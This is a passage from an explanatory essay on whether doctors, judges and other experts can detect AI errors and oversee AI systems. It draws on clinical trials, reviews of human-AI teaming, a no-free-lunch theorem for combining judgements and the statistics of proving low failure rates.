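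Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the team accounted for those similarities. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a different measure, which corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. A hospital that buys the two best models from different companies may therefore get less protection against errors than it expects.

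Some of the trend could come from the tests themselves. If the official answer is wrong for 2% of the questions, those questions make up 5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but 20% for a model that scores 90%. Good models will give the same correct answer to such questions and appear to share a mistake. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random. These effects may exaggerate the overlap, but they are unlikely to explain why nearly every pair of models agreed more often than expected by chance, including pairs with many errors of their own.

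Shared mistakes also distort tests in which one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that the marking model gave less accurate models too much credit, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. Researchers can correct for this by checking some of the marks against known answers.

In hiring, AI models that make the same mistakes can lead every firm to reject the same applicants. Kim's team simulated 20 firms, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank CVs, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Many of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, but anyone the models wrongly ranked low had little chance of being ranked higher by another firm's model.

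These studies compare models with one another, so they don't show that better models also make more of the mistakes doctors make. In Zöller's data, the strongest model correlated with doctors about as much as the weakest did. Five old models are weak evidence, but they give no sign that an AI's errors must become more like a doctor's as the AI improves.

A less accurate doctor can therefore be a better check on an AI than a second AI. Suppose a hospital wants to check the AI from the first example, which is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases. If a second AI is also wrong in 80 cases, and the correlation between their errors is 0.7, both would be wrong in about 58. The doctor is wrong in 100 cases, but the correlation between her errors and the first AI's is 0.3, so both would be wrong in only about 32. But she would disagree with the first AI in 116 cases, compared with 44 for the second AI, and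 somebody would have to decide who was right in each.

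## Whether experts can tell when the AI is wrong

When their errors are independent, the expert and the AI in the earlier example disagree in 164 of 1,000 cases. The AI is right in 92 of these and the expert in 72. A hospital that always followed the AI would make 80 errors overall. Giving the expert the final say reduces that number only if she settles more than 92 of the disagreements (56%) correctly. This is harder than it sounds because she has already formed an opinion in each of these cases, and that opinion is wrong more often than it is right.

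The table compares four ways of settling the disagreements. All four leave the eight errors that the expert and the AI share.

| What the expert does when they disagree | AI's errors corrected (of 72) | New errors (of 92) | Total errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 72 | 92 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 36 | 46 | 90 |
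| Overrides two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers and a quarter of its right ones | 48 | 23 | 55 |

If an AI is more accurate than an expert, she will make fewer errors on average by tossing a coin to choose between its answer and her own than by working alone, even if she has no idea when it is wrong. Augmentation, where experts do better with the AI than without it, is therefore no evidence that they can tell good advice from bad. Complementarity, where expert and AI together do better than either alone, is better evidence, because choosing at random between their answers can't beat always accepting the AI's.

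Experts can rely too much on the AI (automation bias) or reject its advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Persuading an expert to trust the AI more makes her accept more of its right answers, but also more of its wrong ones. To beat the AI here, she must be at least 1.28 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one (92 ÷ 72).

A more accurate AI is harder to supervise. If it made only 20 errors in 1,000 cases, again independently of hers, they would disagree in 116 cases and the AI would be right in 98 of them. To improve on the AI alone, she would have to settle more than 84% of the disagreements correctly. This again assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

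### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments, dating from January 2020 to June 2023, that yielded 370 measured effects. The review is largely a test of whether people can tell when the AI is wrong, because in more than 95% of the combinations a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. But where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it.

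Vaccaro's team suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel review and bird picture experiments described earlier support this. They are comparable because they used the same design, the same pool of people and an AI that was right 73% of the time. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, and nobody found the right answer after both had been wrong, the published accuracies imply that people settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly for hotel reviews and 86% for birds. To match the more accurate of the two, the person or the AI, they needed 69% for hotel reviews and 61% for birds.

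People could have reached the 60% for hotel reviews without recognising when the AI was wrong. Accepting its answer in a random 78% of disagreements would have given the same result. For birds, choosing at random between their own answer and the AI's could not have given more than 61%, however often they chose the AI's, so people must have recognised many of its errors.

Researchers have put much effort into showing people how confident the AI is or why it gave its answer, but neither made a significant difference in the review. Results varied greatly between experiments. Some participants were students or online workers rather than experts, but expertise made no significant difference either.

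Peng Liu and three colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), a review of 52 clinical studies (abstract posted on a health forum by Fitton, 2025). AI could improve clinicians' performance, but the two together rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones.

Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they gave their own answer first. This may be because people who see the AI's answer immediately follow it more often, which makes them more accurate if the AI is better than they are, whether or not they can spot its mistakes. The finding therefore may not count against collecting opinions separately, although it seems to.

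Most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits from human-AI teams, but the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. A reported benefit may therefore be only augmentation, meaning that the team did better than the human alone but not necessarily better than the AI alone.

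### Good advice that doctors did not use

The best-known example of wasted advice is the trial of unmodified GPT-4 that preceded Everett and colleagues' trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave the same written cases to 50 American doctors in late 2023. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, with an estimated difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and its estimated lead over the doctors without it was 16 points (2 to 30).

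The trial is good evidence that access to a capable model is not enough, but weaker evidence that the doctors rejected better answers than their own out of algorithm aversion. Some may never have received the answers that GPT-4 gave the researchers, who had carefully refined their instructions to it and supplied each case in full. The doctors wrote their own questions, and a fifth of those with GPT-4 had never used a language model before. GPT-4's score when it worked alone also comes from only three attempts at each of the six cases.

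*RareLens* (2026), a newer study, found a wider gap. It tested a language-model system for the care of patients with rare diseases and counted a case as a success only when every step was right. The system alone succeeded in 21.3% of cases, doctors using it in 10.0%, and doctors without it in 0.8%. Doctors did much better with the system than without it, but they would have succeeded about twice as often by copying its answers.

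According to epocrates, the JAMA essay by Emanuel and colleagues reports that algorithm aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among the most expert people. If so, hospitals that give their most senior doctors the final say may be choosing the people most likely to reject good advice.

Experts can also misjudge how much an AI's opinion adds to their own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, which is the correlation neglect described earlier. The paper also describes another study in which AI help made some radiologists better and others worse, with no predictable pattern.

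Experience can change how often experts override an AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied radiologists in one hospital system who used software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Some rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

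The falling rate could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust a reliable tool, or that they had stopped checking it. Agreement alone can't show which, so the team looked at later scans. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both radiologist and AI. Some of these diagnoses were probably false alarms, but treatment may have dissolved other clots, and the figure excludes patients who had no further scan.

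### Bad advice that doctors accepted

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. In the trial, 82 doctors in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease, and half of the doctors had the model's help. Those with the model put the right diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those without it. The model alone also scored 33.3%.

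Doctors with the model took an average of 94 seconds per case instead of 206. Consulting it raised their accuracy from 22% to 33%, but their average confidence rose more, from 39% to 57%, so their overconfidence grew from 17 percentage points to 24. The researchers also found signs of substantial over-reliance on the model, while under-reliance was uncommon.

The study used only three cases, and a different selection could easily have favoured either group. Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists, and other scientists have not yet reviewed the paper. Still, the doctors who used Prof. Valmed ended up almost exactly as accurate as the model itself, as one would expect if most of them adopted its answers.

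Researchers can test automation bias more clearly by inserting deliberate errors, because they then know exactly which advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Although all 44 doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model's recommendations, those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received only correct advice.

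This comparison shows that the doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice. Because no group worked without advice, it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and a model's own errors may be easier or harder to notice.

A later trial of a possible remedy has some of the same difficulties. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had added serious errors to three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw a warning cue, which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and gave each recommendation a numerical rating and a green, yellow or red light, based on the average judgement of three other language models.

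Doctors with the cue scored 7.6 points higher than those without it (1.4 to 13.9). The cue pointed them to particular answers, which is more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. But it can work only when the other models detect the error. Models often make the same mistakes, as the comparisons of their wrong answers showed, but they are unlikely to share an error that a researcher has planted in one model's advice. The improvement could therefore be smaller for natural errors. The doctors also had far more errors to catch than they would with a model that errs once in fifty cases, because half of the advice was wrong.

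### Red alerts in Nairobi

Written cases cannot show how clinicians treat an AI's advice with a patient in the room. The largest trial to examine this took place in 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda added a program called AI Consult to its electronic records. The program used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they typed, and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern.

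Clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, treat most of the patients there. Vyonne Njeri, one of the officers, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heartbeat. She listened to his chest, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

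Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 officers to have access to AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

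Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients with AI (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% of those without it (94 of 4,654). But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The figures probably point in different directions because the two groups had very different shares of patients at each clinic. The researchers had randomly assigned officers, not patients. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example shows how such an imbalance can reverse a result.

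| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Healthier patients | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both | 33 of 1,500 (2.2%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failure is more common. In the trial, the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each estimate was very uncertain.

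The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that AI Consult helped. In absolute terms, the interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the tool may have had no effect. The team had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

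The trial is more informative about how officers responded to advice. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases.

Good judgement about bad alerts cannot explain most of the rejections. Even if officers had rejected every neutral or unsafe alert, that would account for only 82 of the 232 rejections, so they must have rejected at least 150 alerts that the panel thought safe and appropriate. At least 289 of the 716 responses the panel disapproved of must have been partial ones, even if it disapproved of every response in which officers followed the advice fully or not at all.

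The officers may have had reasons that the panel could not see from the records. A patient might have refused a test, for example. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being necessary. But these explanations would have to apply very often to excuse most of the 716 responses, and the panel members knew local medical practice.

### Coaching clinicians to respond

An earlier study at 15 of the clinics suggests that clinicians can learn to use more of the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

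These gains did not come immediately. Penda found that in the first weeks, officers in the AI group left serious warnings, called red alerts, unresolved at the end of 35–40% of visits. The rate was about the same in the comparison group, where the software ran but showed officers nothing.

Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool at each clinic, coached officers individually and told them how they ranked among their peers. It also praised those who used the tool well and fixed delays in the software. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and remained at 40% in the group without AI. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with AI in the introductory month, which could easily be due to chance, and 12.7% lower afterwards.

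Coaching that rewards officers for clearing red alerts makes them follow the AI more often, but it does not necessarily help them recognise its mistakes. The independent doctors found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 21% when the signal was green. The alerts were therefore informative, but in more than half of the visits that ended with one, the doctors saw no serious error in the diagnosis. An officer who changed the diagnosis after every red alert might introduce new mistakes.

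The two studies measured different things. In the later trial, too, notes were rated better for diagnosis and treatment plans. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda telephoned patients in the 2025 study, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain.

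OpenAI funded the 2025 study and had employees among its authors, but had no role in designing or analysing the later trial. Reviewers in the 2025 study also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. The trial is therefore stronger evidence about patients, and the earlier study is useful mainly for showing that the tool's effects can depend on how managers introduce it.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

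In many American jurisdictions, a judge sees an algorithm's risk score or recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant, so courts provide a large record of overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined whether judges improve on the algorithm when they override it.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have and less likely to overreact to striking events.

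Meehl expected something close to this when he wrote about the broken leg. Some people can recognise a real exception, but many more think they can. The average for all judges would hide the successful ones, and a court that abolished overrides would lose their contribution. A court could instead reserve overrides for judges with a good record, but it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck. It would also face the selective-labels problem in the New York study, because it would need to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

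### Losing the skill to check

Experts who can now recognise an AI's mistakes may lose that ability if they stop practising the task themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

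The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But a drop of six percentage points is large enough to take seriously, because doctors lose a chance to prevent cancer each time they miss an adenoma.

The opposite seems to have happened in the Nairobi clinics. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the AI's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult, but stayed at 45–50% among those without. The officers with AI Consult seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them, or at least to write notes that did not trigger a red signal.

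A difference in design may explain the contrast. The Polish software marked growths while doctors were looking for them, so it did part of the searching. AI Consult usually responded after officers had written something, which gave them feedback on their own work. Prompt feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for building reliable intuition. However, Korom and colleagues measured the officers while they still had the AI, and did not test how they performed once it was taken away.

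Any loss of skill would make an expert worse at both making decisions and supervising the AI. If the expert in the opening example went from 100 errors to 130 while the AI stayed at 80, she would disagree with the AI more often, and her own answer would be wrong in a larger share of those cases. To make fewer errors than the AI, she would have to settle 63% of the disagreements correctly, instead of 56%.

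### Better ways to settle disagreements

To find out whether a particular group of experts can recognise an AI's mistakes, researchers need each expert's answer before and after seeing its advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses data from seven clinical studies with this design, including one in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of growths in the bowel. Comparing the two answers shows how often doctors switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the advice and how often they did the reverse, whereas a final accuracy score combines the two.

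Under some conditions, doctors seem to benefit from AI advice without simply accepting it. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Keane and Weng, 2025), eye doctors listed possible diagnoses and a plan for each written case, and revised them after reading the output of AMIE, a medical system based on Google's Gemini. The AI alone was about as accurate as the doctors. The doctors improved even when the AI's first diagnosis differed from theirs or was less accurate, apparently because its reasoning helped them reorder their own lists.

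This is encouraging evidence that experts can do more than obey or ignore a machine. It also fits Vaccaro's review, in which people did best with an AI that was not much better than they were. But, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, some of the gain may come from looking at the case a second time.

A hospital could also have another doctor, instead of the first, settle the disagreements. In the opening example, she would review 164 cases. If she were right in 75% of them, 41 errors would remain, plus the eight that the first doctor and the AI shared, for a total of 49. That is well below the AI's 80, but it would require 164 additional readings for every 1,000 cases. The new doctor may find these cases harder than usual, so her ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to her accuracy on them. If she knew which answer came from the AI, the same aversion or excessive trust could also affect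 her decision.

When there is time, another test is often better than another opinion, because it adds information that neither the doctor nor the AI had. A judge who disagrees with a risk score cannot order such a test, because none can show whether the defendant will return to court.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more research on dividing the work in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of their 106 experiments tried this. On average, the combination outperformed the better of the human or AI alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative.

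### Rules that rely on human oversight

In interviews that *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites, clinicians regarded the power to overrule a machine as an essential safety feature. Many legislators agree, as the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act show.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan challenged this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight they require. He also thought the rules could do harm, because an agency that might otherwise have to defend a faulty algorithm can blame the employee who reviews its output.

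Green's evidence predates the medical trials with language models, but most of those trials support his doubts. His claim is too broad if it means that oversight never works, since people caught many of the AI's errors in the bird pictures and a minority of judges improved on an algorithm. The narrower claim that we shouldn't assume oversight works is much harder to dispute.

He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its staff can supervise it. The public could then review the justification and the evidence. A hospital might get this evidence from a trial in which doctors see real AI answers, some of them wrong, to cases with known outcomes. The hospital would count how often the doctors overrode wrong answers and how often they overrode right ones.

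## Whether a combined process can be guaranteed or shown to be safe

A hospital can learn how well its doctors and an AI have worked together on past cases by counting how often the doctors override the AI's right and wrong answers. A guarantee would have to cover future cases. Mathematicians have tried to derive one from the rule that combines the doctor's answer with the AI's, and engineers have tried to infer one from long records without failures.

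### A low standard that almost no rule can meet

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each give a probability that a patient is ill, and the hospital uses a fixed rule to turn the two numbers into a yes or a no. The rule could average them and answer yes above 50%, or follow whichever judge is more confident. A modest requirement is that the rule should never make more errors than the less accurate judge. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that only a rule that in effect always follows the same judge can guarantee this.

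Peng and colleagues prove that every "reliable" rule for combining two judges' probabilities is "non-collaborative". A rule is reliable if it is at least as accurate as the less accurate judge on every possible group of cases. It is non-collaborative if it always gives one particular judge's answer, except perhaps when the other is completely certain. The theorem assumes that both judges are calibrated, that the answer is yes or no, and that all errors count equally. It also assumes that the rule uses only the two probabilities and always gives the same answer for the same pair.

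A constructed group of 350 patients shows how a sensible rule can go wrong.

| Patients | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Truth | Average of the two | Yes if either judge answers yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 10% | ill | 35%: no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| 20 | 60% | 60% | healthy | 60%: yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |
| 30 | 10% | 60% | ill | 35%: no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| 270 | 10% | 10% | healthy | 10%: no (right) | no (right) |

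The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 50 patients a 60% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. She gives another 300 patients a 10% chance, and 30 of them are ill. Working alone, she answers yes above 50% and no below it, so she makes 50 errors: 20 healthy patients she calls ill and 30 ill patients she calls healthy. The AI also makes 50 errors alone. Averaging their probabilities produces 80 errors. Following the more confident judge also produces 80, because an estimate of 10% is further from 50% than an estimate of 60% and therefore overrides it.

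The average fails because the AI's 10% is accurate only across all 300 patients who receive that estimate. The doctor gives 60% to 30 of those patients, and all 30 are ill. Calibration is measured for each judge separately, so it doesn't show how likely illness is when the two disagree.

Answering yes if either judge does would work much better here, with only 20 errors. But suppose the hospital sees another group, in which each probability *p* becomes 1 − *p* and the ill and healthy patients are swapped. The rule now calls 60 healthy patients ill, because for each of them one judge gives 40% and the other 90%. It also misses 20 ill patients to whom both judges give 40%, so it makes 80 errors, while each judge alone still makes 50.

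### How the proof works

The probabilities differ between the two groups, so a cleverer rule could tell the groups apart. A rule that always followed the less confident judge would make only 20 errors in each group. The proof constructs another group in which this rule fails, and the same steps produce such a group for any rule that does not always follow one judge.

Such a rule must differ from the AI for some pair of probabilities. The cleverer rule differs when the doctor gives 60% and the AI gives 10%, because its answer is yes and the AI's is no. The new group therefore starts with 18 healthy patients with these probabilities, and the rule is wrong about all of them.

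The group also needs some ill patients, because the judges would be badly calibrated if all the patients were healthy. It therefore includes 27 ill patients to whom the doctor gives 60% and the AI 100%, and 2 ill patients to whom the doctor gives 100% and the AI 10%. The doctor's 60% now covers 45 patients, of whom 27 (60%) are ill, and the AI's 10% covers 20 patients, of whom 2 (10%) are ill, so both judges are well calibrated. In this group the doctor makes 18 errors and the AI makes 2, while the rule makes at least 18.

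The rule must also contradict the doctor for some pair of probabilities, and here it does so when she gives 10% and the AI gives 60%. Swapping the doctor and the AI in the construction gives a second group, in which she makes 2 errors, the AI makes 18, and the rule again makes at least 18. Across the 94 patients in both groups, each judge makes 20 errors and the rule makes at least 36. Both judges remain calibrated, because a probability such as 60% that is accurate in each group is also accurate in the two combined.

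Peng and colleagues do this for any number of judges and separately treat the case of a judge who gives exactly 50%. They named the result after Wolpert and Macready's 1997 theorem about optimisation, which showed that a method that does well on some problems does worse on others.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof shows that bad groups of cases exist, but not that they are common. It is compatible with the trials in which experts and AI together did better than experts alone, and with combinations that did better than either alone. It does mean that the judges' calibration alone cannot guarantee such a result.

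One exception is when the human is certain. A calibrated doctor who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% is always right, whatever the AI's answer. A hospital could therefore let the AI decide and allow her to override it only when she is certain, as with Meehl's broken leg, and the results would never be worse than the AI's alone. A probability of 95% is not enough, because she may be right much less than 95% of the time when the AI disagrees with her. Real doctors are sometimes certain and wrong, so a hospital would still have to check their record, and even a good record would not guarantee that they will be right in future.

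Combining judgements can also improve accuracy when errors are independent. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if jurors vote independently and are equally accurate, each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror. Three jurors who are each right 80% of the time reach about 90% together. If their accuracy differs, the majority can do worse than the best juror. When one juror is right 95% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only about 82% of the time. Hospitals cannot count on independence, since doctors and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard.

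The most practical remedy is to collect data on how the judges behave together, as learning to defer does. If the hospital in the first example had recorded the 60 disagreements and their outcomes, it would have seen that the patient was ill every time and could have chosen to answer yes whenever either judge did. It could then expect fewer errors as long as new patients resembled the old ones.

The theorem also depends on how the hospital counts errors. If it counts only misses, answering yes whenever either judge does always meets the standard. If it scores the probabilities by their squared error, the average of the two judges' probabilities is never worse than the worse judge. Among the 350 patients, the average has a total squared error of 35.25, compared with 39 for each judge, even though it gives 30 more wrong answers than either judge.

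The theorem also doesn't cover rules that involve chance. Tossing a coin to choose a judge for each patient would meet the standard on average, but it could not be expected to beat the better judge. The theorem does not obviously extend to questions with more than two answers either, such as which of several diseases a patient has.

### Three hundred thousand cases without a failure

A hospital that cannot prove its process safe in advance can test it. If the true rate of serious failure is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is at least 5% when *p* is no higher than about 3/*n*. If the test finds no serious failures, about 3/*n* is therefore the upper end of the usual 95% confidence range for the failure rate.

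Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read reports of operations with no complications. The rule holds for more than about 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above 1%, but not one of 0.5%. The same rule gives the figure of about 1 in 80 for Utah's first 250 prescription patients.

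To show that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases, the hospital needs about 300,000 cases without a failure. The AI group in the MASAI trial had only about 53,000 women. Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 13,000 failures a year if the system were used in all 1.3 billion American health care visits.

A good process could easily fail this test. If its true failure rate were 1 in 200,000, half the allowed rate, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 cases without a failure. After one failure, the hospital would need about 474,000 cases in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

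The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they spot only half, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. A computer can run the AI on stored cases overnight, but testing the combined process also requires a doctor to work through them. At five minutes a case, 300,000 cases would take 25,000 hours of doctors' time, or about 14 years of full-time work for one doctor.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, described the limits of a clean record in another way. They asked what an observer with no earlier beliefs about a program should expect after it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is:

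*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no earlier reason to trust it can give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can be more optimistic, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier belief rather than the test. An observer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing must essentially have believed it at the start.

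A developer's good record does not justify such a strong belief either. By a similar calculation, if all eight of a company's earlier products met their safety targets, the ninth has a 9 in 10 chance of meeting its target. Even this figure assumes the ninth is the same kind of product. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no accepted way of measuring how similar two pieces of software are.

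Sometimes, though, earlier knowledge is strong enough that it should inform the decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects that upper bounds chosen out of caution can lead to worse decisions. Suppose doctors using an old system harm 2% of patients, and a new system has harmed none of its first 100. The upper bound for the new system is 3%, so a hospital comparing this bound with the old rate would keep the old system. But if laboratory tests and results from similar systems suggest a rate well below 2%, the new system is probably safer. The hospital should consider all the evidence when choosing a system, and use the bound to decide how closely to monitor the new one.

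### Testing two safeguards together

Having the doctor and the AI check each other may not let hospitals avoid such long tests. Multiplying their miss rates, each estimated from a few hundred cases, gives the rate at which both miss an emergency only if their misses are independent. If each misses 1 in 100 emergencies, multiplying gives 1 in 10,000 for both, but the rate is about 1 in 325 with the correlation of roughly 0.3 found between doctors and language models.

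Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed how much a combined system's reliability can depend on whether its parts fail independently. They imagined three versions of a program that control a life-critical system by voting once a second. Each version gives a wrong answer in one vote in a million, and the system fails if at least two are wrong in the same vote. If the errors are independent, the chance of a failure in any given hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

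Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem in time. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could run the system for 100 years, about 876,000 hours, and probably never see two programs fail together. If they concluded that the programs were independent, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. To show that joint failures are rare, engineers have to observe the whole system for long enough to see them, so adding a second safeguard doesn't shorten the test.

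For aircraft, such a test would take too long. Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. The average time to a failure would be ten billion hours, or more than a million years, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure. Such a strict requirement is reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that with one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one in 30 years.

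Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, a test that would otherwise take a million years takes 16 months. Diagnostic AI may also receive cases slowly and be quick to run, but somebody has to know the right answer for every test case, and good reference standards are much scarcer than computing time.

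### What engineers concluded

*Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on software to fly, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify that software.

Some experts thought engineers should stop making numerical claims they could not support. Ladkin (2005) advised them to give up claims of extremely low failure rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replied that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He argued that engineers who only follow a standard when they could have measured reliability may miss chances to reduce the risk.

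Looking back after about 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) disagreed both with people who rejected probabilities and with people who defended certification based on good practice by arguing that measurement was difficult. They argued that engineers need to estimate how often systems that follow each practice fail in order to decide which practices are better. They also denied having set a universal limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubts then became whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the answers was correct.

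They also distinguished evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it has no faults. Good engineering practice may support the claim that a short, simple program has no faults and so will never fail. Nobody can make that argument for a doctor and an AI predicting how a patient will fare, because some of their errors are unavoidable.

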